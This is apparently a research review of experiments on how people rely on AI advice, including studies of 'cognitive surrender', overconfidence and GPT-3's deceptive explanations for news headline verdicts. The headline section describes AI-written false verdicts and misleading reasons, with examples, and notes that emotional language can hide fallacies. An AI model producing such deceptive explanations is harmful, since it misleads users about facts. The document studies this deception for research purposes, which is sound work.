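After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about trust in AI and five about need for cognition, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. Shaw and Nave report the links between these traits and behaviour as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and each ratio compares the odds for people who differ by one standard deviation on a trait. A ratio above 1 means that people with higher scores were more likely to show the behaviour, and a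 ratio below 1 means they were less likely to.

| Trait | Consulting the assistant (Study 1) | Following wrong advice once consulted (Study 1) | Following any advice once consulted (Study 2) | Following wrong advice rather than correctly overriding it (pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 2.51 | 4.36 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (*p* = .41) | 0.84 (*p* = .16) | 0.46 |
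| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (*p* = .06) | 0.23 | 1.09 (*p* = .48) | 0.37 |

More trusting participants consulted the assistant more often and were more likely to accept its advice. Both findings were replicated in Study 2.

In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, asked for help less, but once they had asked, they were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer. The link with consulting was uncertain in Study 2 (*p* = .10). A second analysis of the same data found a highly significant difference in need for cognition between frequent users and the rest, but it had about 2,400 degrees of freedom for 485 people, so it must have counted each person several times, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

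Fluid intelligence showed almost the reverse pattern in Study 1, where it strongly predicted rejecting wrong advice and only weakly predicted consulting the assistant less. In Study 2 it predicted neither.

In the pooled analysis, by contrast, all three traits were associated with whether participants adopted a wrong answer. The analysis covered puzzles from all three studies on which a participant had consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer. Participants adopted that answer in 73.2 per cent of cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7 per cent, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1 per cent. As a rough illustration of the odds ratios, if the last group is excluded, an average participant would adopt the wrong answer about 79 per cent of the time. The figure would be about 94 per cent for someone one standard deviation higher in trust, 63 per cent for someone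 one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, and 58 per cent for someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence.

These results are compatible with the weaker ones from the single studies. Study 1 had only about 440 cases in which someone asked for help and got a wrong answer, so its non-significant estimate for need for cognition was imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 1.51, which includes both the pooled value of 0.46 and no effect. The pooled data measured the relationship more precisely.

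The pooled analysis also uses a different outcome, comparing participants who adopted the wrong answer with those who both overrode it and solved the puzzle. A participant who distrusted the assistant but could not find the solution therefore does not count as having resisted. This makes any trait associated with solving puzzles look more strongly linked to resisting wrong advice.

The analysis in Study 2 appears to have combined right and wrong advice. Good solvers agree with the assistant when it is right and disagree when it is wrong, so the two tendencies cancel out and fluid intelligence seems to have no effect. Trust raises agreement in both cases, which would explain why its effect remained.

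Another pooled analysis covered all puzzles with the assistant available, whether or not participants consulted it. The odds of a correct answer were 16 times higher with right advice than with wrong advice. Need for cognition lowered this ratio (multiplying it by 0.83), as did fluid intelligence (0.69), while trust raised it (2.81). Need for cognition gave little protection by this measure, since someone one standard deviation above average would still have odds about 13 times higher with right advice.

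Other research supports the idea that traits affect whether people ask an AI at all. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 810 online volunteers judge whether statements about food were facts or myths. Participants could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. Those with a stronger tendency towards "buckpassing", or leaving decisions to others, were more likely to look at the verdict and spent less time on the explanation. Those who scored high on "vigilance", the habit of gathering information carefully before deciding, spent more time on the explanation. Mei and colleagues conclude that buckpassers are more susceptible to an AI's misinformation. This goes a step beyond the evidence, because their main findings concern what people looked at, how long they read and how much they said they relied on ChatGPT, and a person can spend a long time reading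 a false explanation and still believe it.

### Resisting the assistant or solving the puzzle

Shaw and Nave's experiments show less about cognitive reflection than their use of the CRT might suggest. The assistant gave advice on the CRT itself, so the experiments had no separate measure of how reflective each person was beforehand. One passage in the paper lists low cognitive reflection among the traits that make people vulnerable, but the questionnaire measured need for cognition, which Frederick found to be only weakly related to cognitive reflection.

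Using the CRT as the task also makes it hard to tell scrutiny from skill. A participant who solves a puzzle before consulting the assistant may reject a wrong answer because they already know the right one, without examining the assistant's reasoning. Another may doubt the assistant, look for an error, fail to find one and follow the advice. The first participant would look more resistant to misleading advice even though the second scrutinised it more.

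People rejected a wrong answer but still failed to solve the puzzle in 7.1 per cent of cases overall and 13.8 per cent under time pressure. These cases are the best evidence that people can doubt an answer without having the skill to correct it. Some of the failures under time pressure may be from people who ran out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted a missed deadline as an error.

A researcher could separate skill at solving the puzzles from scrutiny of the AI's advice by measuring how well each person solves similar puzzles alone, then comparing people of equal skill. Studies 2 and 3 gave each person only one puzzle without AI, which is far too few. The distinction matters outside the laboratory because people often consult an AI about things they cannot work out themselves. If fluid intelligence protects people from wrong advice only by helping them find the answer themselves, it will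 help little with medical or legal questions.

One study did measure cognitive reflection separately, before the task. In *Do students need to think hard?*, Moșoi, Maican and colleagues (2025) gave 487 Romanian students a need for cognition questionnaire, a cognitive reflection test and then a set of economics problems. The students could use a chatbot, a spreadsheet, a calculator or pen and paper, and about half used AI. Students who scored high on both measures solved more problems and relied less on AI. Those who were less reflective and less satisfied by completing complex tasks trusted AI more.

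This fits the view that reflective people consult AI less, but it does not show that they are better at rejecting bad advice. Moșoi and colleagues did not control what the chatbots answered. They report that AI lowered performance, but the students chose whether to use it, and weaker students may have been more likely to do so. The data are also from May and June 2023, when chatbots were much worse at such problems.

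Shaw and Nave measured trust only after the task, so catching the assistant's errors could have lowered participants' trust. This effect is most likely in Study 3, where about half the participants had just received feedback on every answer.

The assistant was also wrong about half the time, whereas current models rarely fail on puzzles like these. Participants who had used a chatbot before had good reason to expect right answers, so some of what looks like uncritical acceptance may have been reasonable trust based on that experience. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found direct evidence that expectations matter. Its participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with advice from an AI. When the AI was inaccurate and they weren't told, they did worse than they could have done alone. Their performance recovered when they learned how accurate it was.

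Whether frequent users of the assistant solve more puzzles than other people also depends on how often it is wrong. In Study 2, without a time limit, frequent users solved 80.0 per cent of puzzles with right advice and 20.4 per cent with wrong advice, while people who rarely or never used it solved 51.5 per cent. At those rates, frequent users would do better overall if the assistant were right more than about 52 per cent of the time. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, they would solve about 77 per cent. People might behave differently with a more reliable assistant, and participants chose for themselves how often to use it, but trusting an AI that is usually right would clearly improve results on tasks like this one.

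### The concept of cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a limited task but stay in charge of the reasoning, as when they use a calculator for arithmetic. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which they see as narrower, covering particular errors of omission and commission, whereas surrender is a broader dependence in which deliberate thinking stops. They add that surrender can be rational, since a person may do best by deferring to a system with a better record.

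The concept is part of what they call Tri-System Theory, which adds AI, as "System 3", to the intuitive System 1 and the deliberate System 2 of dual-process accounts. According to the theory, people may take System 3's answer before System 1 or System 2 has produced one.

The experiments measure surrender only indirectly. Surrender is defined by how little a person scrutinises the advice, but Shaw and Nave counted final answers that matched a wrong answer from the assistant. That count includes people who checked the rationale and found it convincing, and people who had already made the same mistake. It leaves out people who accepted right answers without thinking, even though they surrendered just as fully. It is also odd that a person who overrode the assistant and solved the puzzle counts as having "offloaded", since they did the work themselves. Records of how long people spent on the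 assistant's rationale, or of what they wrote down while deciding, would measure surrender more directly.

Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with the help of an AI model, calls the attempt to bring AI into dual-process theory long overdue, but the experiments do not test whether AI forms a third system of thought (System 3). No participants received the same answers from a human expert or a printed key, so the results cannot show that people defer to AI differently than they defer to other sources. Seven puzzles also cannot establish that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, a claim that Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, attributes to them.

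Surrender may also differ from trust, although trust was its strongest predictor. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* distinguishes confidence in a tool's accuracy from letting the tool steer one's thinking. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, one participant did not fully trust the AI but still considered its suggestions because "it has better knowledge than me".

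Other researchers have applied the term "surrender" beyond puzzles. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who had generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge, and interprets this as surrender across a whole population. It argues that calculators and search engines saved effort without a similar loss because students still had to do the reasoning. This interpretation is plausible, but other changes in how students work could also explain the lost knowledge.

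Shaw and Nave's paper appeared as a preprint in January 2026, and other researchers were still citing it as one in July. Its central result, that accuracy rises and falls with the quality of the advice, held in all three studies. The findings on traits are less settled, because they varied between studies and come from one research group using one kind of task.

### Confidence and awareness of being influenced

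Access to the assistant made people surer of their answers. In Study 1, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 65.3 without AI and 77.0 with it, a rise of 11.7 points. Some of the increase was justified, since the group with AI solved about 51 per cent of puzzles, counting those with right and wrong advice together, compared with 45.8 per cent in the group without. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, and it was not reliably lower among people who had received more wrong answers from the assistant.

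In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and their ratings did not differ between puzzles with right advice and those with wrong advice. Seemingly, they could not tell when the assistant had misled them. They did have some sense of when they were right, since 10 points more confidence in an answer went with 22 per cent higher odds that it was correct.

A larger effect appears when people know little about the subject themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer.

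In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In the second, which used pre-recorded AI answers, the rate fell from 44 to 3 per cent. In the third, when participants were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. Participants consulted the AI on about nine questions in ten, far more often than Shaw and Nave's participants did, probably because the questions asked for facts, such as the colour of a uniform, that people cannot work out by reasoning.

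Marcoccia and colleagues then paid participants 10 cents for a correct answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining. In the experiment that also measured confidence, participants with access to AI consulted it somewhat less (4.93 times out of six, down from 5.44) and gave more correct answers (17 per cent, up from 10), but they still declined only 2 per cent of the questions. In a later experiment that reminded people of the stakes at every question, those with AI declined 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 41 per cent for those without it.

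Marcoccia and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that people set a lower threshold for answering when a fluent reply is at hand. The confidence figures could also mean that people kept the same threshold and answered more often because they believed the AI. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile whenever a person thinks they are more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and average confidence under these stakes was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. If so, their mistake was believing the AI too much, and correcting their view of its accuracy would lead them to say "I don't know" more often again.

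In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. With no stakes, participants declined only 1 per cent of the questions and got 7 per cent right, while those without AI declined 35 per cent and got 27 per cent right. Search engines and writing tools increasingly present AI answers in this way. A trait that protects people by making them less likely to consult an AI, as need for cognition did in Shaw and Nave's first study, would not help when the answer appears automatically. Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure traits, so nobody has tested this directly.

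High confidence in a wrong answer does not show whether people know where the answer came from. Shaw and Nave suggest that users may not know when or why they have deferred to an AI, but they did not ask participants about it. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) asked students in China to rate how much ChatGPT had influenced them on each of 24 questions about reasoning, data and the credibility of information. The students answered each question first alone and then after a conversation with ChatGPT, whose errors were not planted. Among the 114 students who used ChatGPT freely, the ratings correlated only weakly with actual agreement with its advice (a correlation of .24), and Ren concludes that students tended to underestimate their reliance. These students accepted 62.4 per cent of wrong recommendations, compared with 39.7 per cent among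 students who also answered three questions prompting them to reflect.

There are good reasons to give this study little weight. Its measure of underestimation compares each student's rating and behaviour with the averages for all students who used ChatGPT, so it can show that some students underestimated their reliance more than others, but not whether any student's rating was accurate. The reported figures also conflict. In the group that used ChatGPT freely, its advice was right on 66.3 per cent of questions, students' final answers matched it on 59 per cent overall, and they accepted 62.4 per cent of the wrong advice. These figures imply that students answered at most about 51 per cent of the questions correctly, but Ren reports 72.4 per cent.

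In interviews for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, software engineering students said they had stopped evaluating the AI's output and turned to it even more when they got stuck. Some felt ashamed of relying on it instead of their own knowledge, and some compared its confident errors to gaslighting. They could recognise their dependence in hindsight, but this ability had done little to stop them at the time. Interviews cannot show how many other students never noticed their dependence.

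## Judging a false explanation: the news headline experiment

Readers cannot work out from a headline alone whether it is true, as they can work out the answer to a reasoning puzzle. If an AI gives false reasons for its verdict on a headline, readers can judge those reasons only by their own knowledge and by whether the reasons are coherent. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people in the United States to rate the truth of news headlines before and after an AI system gave its verdict. The paper is the conference version of their 2024 preprint.

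Each participant rated 20 headlines from a set of 28 on a scale from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), which produced 11,780 final ratings. After each first rating, the AI labeled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. For 289 people, the feedback was only this label. The other 300 also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive, labeling a true headline false or a false one true, and participants learned this only at the end.

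The researchers had GPT-3 write five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. They ranked the explanations by how closely each one matched its headline and how little it repeated itself, then checked the facts and logic of the top-ranked ones. They called an explanation logically valid if the AI's verdict would have to be right whenever the explanation was true.

One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one was that it had announced a national bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with a stop in Raleigh. This explanation is logically invalid because a bus tour with another name would not show that "Abort-a-Palooza" existed.

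A reader could notice that gap without knowing anything about Planned Parenthood, but other deceptive explanations had no such gap. One true headline reported that President Biden would include a minimum tax on billionaires in his budget proposal. According to the deceptive explanation, he had once supported such a tax but would leave it out of the budget. If that were true, the headline would be false, so only a reader who knew about the budget could tell that the explanation was wrong.

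### What the explanations added

The average final ratings below follow from the coefficients of the study's main regression.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

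In Danry and colleagues' regression, deceptive verdicts raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Explanations added 0.32 to the first effect and −0.40 to the second, bringing the total for true headlines to −1.41. The paper reports the effects on true headlines as −1.72 and −0.72, but these are interaction terms, which measure how much the effects on true headlines differ from those on false ones. The effects on true headlines are the sums 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01 and 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40.

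Deceptive verdicts given without an explanation nearly erased the difference between ratings of true and false headlines, and deceptive explanations slightly reversed it. Even then, the average rating of false headlines stayed below 3, the midpoint of the scale. The effect on true headlines was more serious, because people who would have leaned towards believing them now leaned towards rejecting them. The verdict alone accounted for about 70 per cent of the total effect on both kinds of headline.

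These effects are differences between deceptive and honest feedback. Honest feedback itself brings people closer to the truth, so the differences overstate the harm of deceptive feedback relative to having no AI. Compared with people's own first ratings, deceptive explanations reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. People changed their ratings of false headlines by an average of 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. For true headlines, the averages were 0.54 and 0.94. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and it favours deceptive explanations because someone who already doubts a false headline can change their rating only a little when an honest AI agrees, but much more when a deceptive AI disagrees.

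*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022), a pilot study by the same group, supports a more modest conclusion. In it, 128 people judged 14 headlines. Honest explanations raised accuracy from 53 to 84 per cent on true headlines and from 63 to 79 per cent on false ones, while deceptive explanations lowered it to 42 and 26 per cent respectively. Averaged over the two kinds of headline, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points and deceptive ones lowered it by about the same amount.

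Explanations mattered less in a second part of the experiment, which Danry and colleagues discuss mainly in the preprint. Another 610 people rated trivia statements, such as the true claim that Australia is wider than the moon. Deceptive verdicts without explanations raised belief in false statements by 1.19 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.38. Adding explanations had no significant further effect (0.01 for false statements and −0.27 for true ones). The researchers suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and so accept a verdict without reasons. The verdicts alone may also have moved people so far that explanations could add little.

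For false statements, the added effect of explanations was 0.32 with headlines (standard error 0.12) and 0.01 with trivia (standard error 0.15), but chance could account for this difference (*p* ≈ .11).

### Cognitive reflection

Participants rated their knowledge of each headline's topic during the task, then answered three CRT items and six questions about their trust in the AI afterwards. The next table combines coefficients from the paper's appendix to show how the effect of deceptive feedback changed with each additional standard deviation of a trait. If a trait protected people, its figure would be negative for false headlines and positive for true ones.

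| | False headlines, verdict only | False headlines, with explanation | True headlines, verdict only | True headlines, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of deception | 0.71 | 1.03 | −1.01 | −1.41 |
| Change with CRT score | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Change with trust in AI | 0.35 | 0.34 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Change with self-rated knowledge | −0.05 | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

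None of the interactions between CRT scores and deception was significant. The estimates hint that higher scorers were slightly protected against deceptive verdicts without explanations, but not against those with explanations. The trivia data show the opposite pattern, with slight signs of protection only when people saw explanations. Both patterns are therefore probably noise, rather than evidence that explanations overcome the benefit of reflection.

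Danry and colleagues tested directly whether CRT scores changed what explanations added to deception. Their text gives interactions of 0.13 for false headlines and 0.25 for true ones, both with *p* = .15. They report no confidence intervals, but approximate ones can be derived from the *p*-values. A *p*-value of .15 means that an estimate lies about 1.44 standard errors from zero. For false headlines the standard error is then 0.13 ÷ 1.44, or 0.09, and the 95 per cent interval is:

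0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.09, or about −0.05 to 0.31

The same calculation for true headlines gives an interval of about −0.09 to 0.59, but the appendix table lists the coefficient as −0.25, which would make the interval −0.59 to 0.09. The table is probably right, because the text and table also disagree on sign in the results on logical validity, where only the table's sign fits the average ratings.

For false headlines, explanations added 0.32 on average. At the upper derived limit, they would add 0.63 for someone one standard deviation above the average CRT score and almost nothing for someone one standard deviation below it. At the lower limit, they would add 0.27 for the high scorer. Reflective people could therefore be much more susceptible to false explanations than others, but are unlikely to be much less susceptible. For true headlines, the interval is too wide to support either conclusion.

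The study was also too small to reliably detect anything but a large interaction. With a standard error of 0.09, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true interaction of about 0.25 per standard deviation, which is more than three-quarters of the average effect of the explanations.

Reflection seems unlikely to protect people strongly against deceptive feedback as a whole when a false verdict comes with reasons. Among participants who saw explanations, the feedback on false headlines had an effect of 1.03. A rough calculation that treats this group and the verdict-only group as independent gives an interval of −0.1 to 0.15 for the change in that effect per standard deviation of reflection. Among participants who saw only verdicts, the effect was 0.71 and the interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.04, so reflection could have reduced the effect by about a third per standard deviation, or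 not at all.

Correcting for measurement error in the three-item test, using a reliability of 0.60, would make these estimates about 1.3 times as large and widen their intervals, but it would not change the overall pattern.

The standard errors allow for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same headline, according to the captions in the appendix. Their size supports this, since they are about twice as large as independent ratings would produce. The methods section instead states that the analysis assumes independent errors, which would have made the standard errors too small because each person gave 20 ratings. Correcting for repeated ratings works less well with few headlines, though, and only 11 of the 28 were false. Another 11 false headlines might have given noticeably different results.

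### Whether the AI overrode reflection

Danry and colleagues suggest that an AI presented as a fact-checker might override the link between cognitive reflection and the ability to recognise false news. To show this, they would first need to find the link in their own participants. They could have looked for it, because everyone rated each headline before the AI responded, but neither version of the paper reports how CRT scores related to those first ratings. If the three CRT items did not predict first ratings in this sample, the AI had no link to override. Other researchers could check this, because Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues released the raw ratings in 2023 with *AI systems that generate deceptive explanations can amplify beliefs in false information*.

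The paper offers three reasons why reflection might not have helped. One is that people defer to technology. In the pilot study, some explanations were labelled as coming from an AI and others as coming from a human fact-checker. Accuracy was nearly the same under both labels (57.6 and 56.1 per cent), and so was trust, which gives little support to the idea that AI has a special authority. People may still have deferred to any source presented as a fact-checker.

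Newer evidence suggests that an AI label can make people more critical. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people rate how logical comments on news stories were. Some comments contained fallacies, such as a sweeping conclusion from a few cases. On a five-point scale, participants rated these 2.53 on average when they were labelled as AI-written and 3.35 when they were labelled as human-written. The label made no such difference for comments without fallacies.

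Danry and colleagues also propose that explanations overwhelm readers with unfamiliar facts. This is plausible for the people who saw explanations, and it fits the billionaire tax example, where readers could not detect the falsehood by reflecting. It cannot explain the lack of a clear CRT effect among people who saw only a verdict, with no supporting facts.

After deceptive feedback, people barely distinguished true headlines from false ones, so reflective people had ample room to do better than others. The ratings therefore do not fit the remaining suggestion, a ceiling effect in which reflective people already judge headlines about as well as anyone can.

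The preprint's abstract states that cognitive reflection and trust in AI do not necessarily protect people from deceptive explanations. The conference version is more cautious. Its abstract omits this claim, and its results section describes the findings on cognitive reflection as exploratory, although its list of contributions still includes the claim. Both versions list need for cognition among the traits analyzed, but neither reports a result for it.

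### Trust and self-rated knowledge

Trust had a much clearer association with being misled. The interactions are 0.38 for false headlines and −0.64 for true ones in the text, and 0.35 and −0.58 in the appendix. Both versions are highly significant. In the appendix, a bare deceptive verdict raised belief in false headlines by about 1.16 for people one standard deviation above average in trust and by 0.46 for people one standard deviation below. The trivia data show the same pattern (0.38 and −0.84).

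More trusting people also gained slightly more from honest verdicts. For each standard deviation of trust, these verdicts widened the difference between people's ratings of true and false headlines by a further 0.13. More trusting people therefore seem to follow the AI more in general, which does more harm than usual in an experiment where half of the feedback is false.

Explanations did not significantly enlarge the effect of trust. The estimates were −0.01 for false headlines and −0.11 for true ones. The estimate for false headlines has a standard error of 0.09, which gives an interval of about −0.19 to 0.17, so trust could still have altered the added effect of explanations by half. The results suggest that trusting people were more easily misled whether or not the AI gave reasons, but they provide little evidence on whether reasons affected them differently from less trusting people.

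Participants reported their trust only after the task, so the association could also arise because catching false verdicts lowered people's trust.

Danry and colleagues report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable believed false headlines more after deceptive explanations (0.18, *p* = .02), and they suggest overconfidence as a reason. MIT Media Lab's summary of the study, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), describes people confident in their knowledge as paradoxically more influenced in some cases.

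The figure of 0.18 is another interaction. Adding up the relevant coefficients shows that each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge went with 0.18 points less belief in false headlines after an honest explanation, but only 0.05 points less after a deceptive one, which is almost no relationship. So people who felt knowledgeable lost the advantage they had with honest feedback and ended up about as misled as everyone else. With true headlines they kept much of their advantage, believing them 0.21 points more per standard deviation even after a deceptive explanation.

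Danry and colleagues asked people to rate their knowledge of a topic after the AI had given its feedback. Believing a false explanation could have made people feel better informed, which would link self-rated knowledge to belief even if they had not been overconfident beforehand. The effect also did not appear with trivia (estimate −0.16, not significant). The researchers recommend that future studies test knowledge objectively before the task, which would show whether knowing about a topic helps.

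### Logical validity as a brake on persuasion

For false headlines, deceptive explanations appeared to be less persuasive if they were logically invalid (−0.35, *p* = .02). Invalidity made no reliable difference for true headlines (*p* = .13).

An exploratory analysis in the preprint found a similar pattern. The researchers had GPT-4 estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the public was to think that each explanation supported its verdict. For false headlines, moving from 0 to 1 on this scale corresponded to a difference of 1.26 points in belief. For true headlines, the relationship was close to zero (−0.10, after adding the interaction). GPT-4's estimates of how likely people were to accept the facts in the explanation did not reliably predict belief for either type of headline.

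Danry and colleagues infer that it is harder to make people believe something false than to make them doubt something true. Any hint of unreliability may be enough to create doubt. For example, one deceptive explanation for a true headline about Biden's falling approval ratings described who had paid for the poll, which gives readers a reason to hesitate but does not show that the headline is false.

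The finding for false headlines calls for caution because each of the 11 headlines had only one deceptive explanation, which was valid for four of them and invalid for seven. One invalid explanation accompanied the claim that former vice-president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, while a valid one supported the claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it. People may have resisted the Cheney story because it was absurd. Comparing valid and invalid explanations of the same headline would remove this problem.

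The analysis also seems to have included people who never saw an explanation. The paper describes it as limited to those who did, which would mean 6,000 ratings, but the table lists 11,780. Its coefficients imply an average rating of about 2.5 for true headlines after deceptive feedback, which matches the average for all participants rather than the 2.36 for those who saw explanations. It is unclear how the researchers coded validity for people who saw only a verdict, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than −0.35.

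Some of the labels are also debatable. One headline was that Putin had bombed a villa owned by Biden, and the explanation supporting it was that bombs had hit a road near the villa. The researchers classed this explanation as valid, although bombs hitting a nearby road does not show that the villa was hit.

### Whether teaching logic would help

The conference paper and the Media Lab's summary recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This goes beyond what the experiment tested, since the researchers did not train participants or measure how well they could spot a logical flaw. They also do not report whether participants with high CRT scores were especially good at resisting the invalid explanations, which would have been a natural test of the idea.

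By design, half of the 28 deceptive explanations for headlines and half of the 28 honest ones were logically invalid. One invalid honest explanation, for a false story that the immunologist Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize, was that Barack Obama had won it in 2009. A reader with perfect logic would have rejected half of each kind. In this experiment, therefore, logic alone could make people more cautious about explanations but could not help them tell honest from deceptive feedback. It would help more where falsehood and bad logic tend to occur together, as they may in some kinds of propaganda.

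People can notice bad reasoning when asked to look for it. Nahar and colleagues gave their participants a short introduction to fallacies, and under every label the participants rated fallacious comments as less logical than sound ones. However, they were judging logic rather than deciding what to believe. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) connects the two, reporting that people found arguments more convincing when they detected no fallacy in them. It also reports that people's accuracy in detecting fallacies fell by 5.5 per cent, relative to the original arguments, after a language model had rewritten them in emotional terms. An AI that sets out to mislead could therefore use emotional language to make its fallacies harder to detect.

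Research on teaching these skills has not yet tested the recommendation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built an AI tutor that asks learners for evidence, questions their assumptions and refutes weak arguments. In their main human evaluation, 20 people rated it a better tutor than ordinary language models. These ratings do not show that learners later resist a deceptive AI.

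A different kind of training, which taught people about AI rather than logic, did reduce susceptibility to AI persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, and were then less easily persuaded by AI in realistic scenarios. The training improved their self-reported understanding of AI and did not change their trust in it, but neither measure explained the reduction in persuasion, so it is not clear why the training worked.

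### Newer models

GPT-3 was already old when the conference paper appeared, and nobody seems to have repeated the headline experiment with a newer model. Danry and colleagues argue that better models could write more persuasive falsehoods if someone got around their safeguards. But the researchers had selected GPT-3's best explanations, so the gap between these and a newer model's ordinary output may be smaller than GPT-3's age suggests. Participants have also changed, since few people had much experience of chatbots or their mistakes at the time of the experiment.

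Studies suggest that the basic effect also occurs in other tasks. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people judged the political leaning of news articles. Those who saw explanations from GPT-4 became more confident and moved towards its labels, including labels that differed from the reference labels. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people judged more of an AI's answers correct when they saw its explanations or reasoning, and that many of the answers they accepted after one-sided explanations were wrong.

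The finding on logical validity may depend more on which model wrote the explanations. GPT-3 often gave reasons that had little to do with the headline. For a false story about Michelle Obama filing for divorce, its deceptive explanation was a quotation about Hillary Clinton's election campaign. A current model would rarely make such an obvious mistake, so readers would have fewer logical flaws to notice in its false explanations.

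## Why studies of AI explanations and prompts to reflect disagree

Designers of AI systems have long hoped that explanations would help people catch errors by letting them see when a system's reasons are poor. In Danry and colleagues' main experiment, explanations written to deceive made people worse at catching errors. When systems were sometimes wrong but not designed to deceive, explanations made people more likely to accept the errors in some experiments, less likely in others, and made no measurable difference in many.

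### Reviews, law questions and mazes

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave online workers three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. They chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person (84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the law questions). In most earlier experiments, the AI was much more accurate than its users, so people could score higher simply by following it more.

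Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, which was either highlighted words that supported the verdict (for reviews) or an argument of one or two sentences (for law questions). When the AI recommended a wrong option on a law question, a researcher had written the argument to support that option, so it was much like a deceptive explanation.

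On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence and 88 per cent for those who also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and law questions, they tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

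The exception was book reviews, where people who saw explanations did 5 per cent better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone could correctly judge the reviews the AI got wrong. The AI's mistakes were therefore obvious, and because participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, they may have come to rely on it less.

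To make any difference, an explanation had to improve on the AI's confidence figures, which were already a good guide to its errors. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence figures.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a clearer benefit. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with four possible exits, helped by a simulated AI that named the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

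In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted routes reduced overreliance on AI in hard mazes (50 by 50 squares). The estimated reduction, on the statistical model's scale, was 1.74 for hard mazes (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76), 0.92 for medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08) and 0.16 for easy ones (−1.68 to 2.17). The intervals for hard and medium mazes overlap heavily, so the benefit may begin at medium difficulty.

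Later studies varied the explanation and the pay. People relied on wrong answers more when the explanation gave directions in words ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the route, and no less than when they saw no explanation. When the route turned blue at the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the payment for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

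| Task | Explanation of a wrong answer | Compared with | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | Highlighted words | Answer and confidence | Less accurate |
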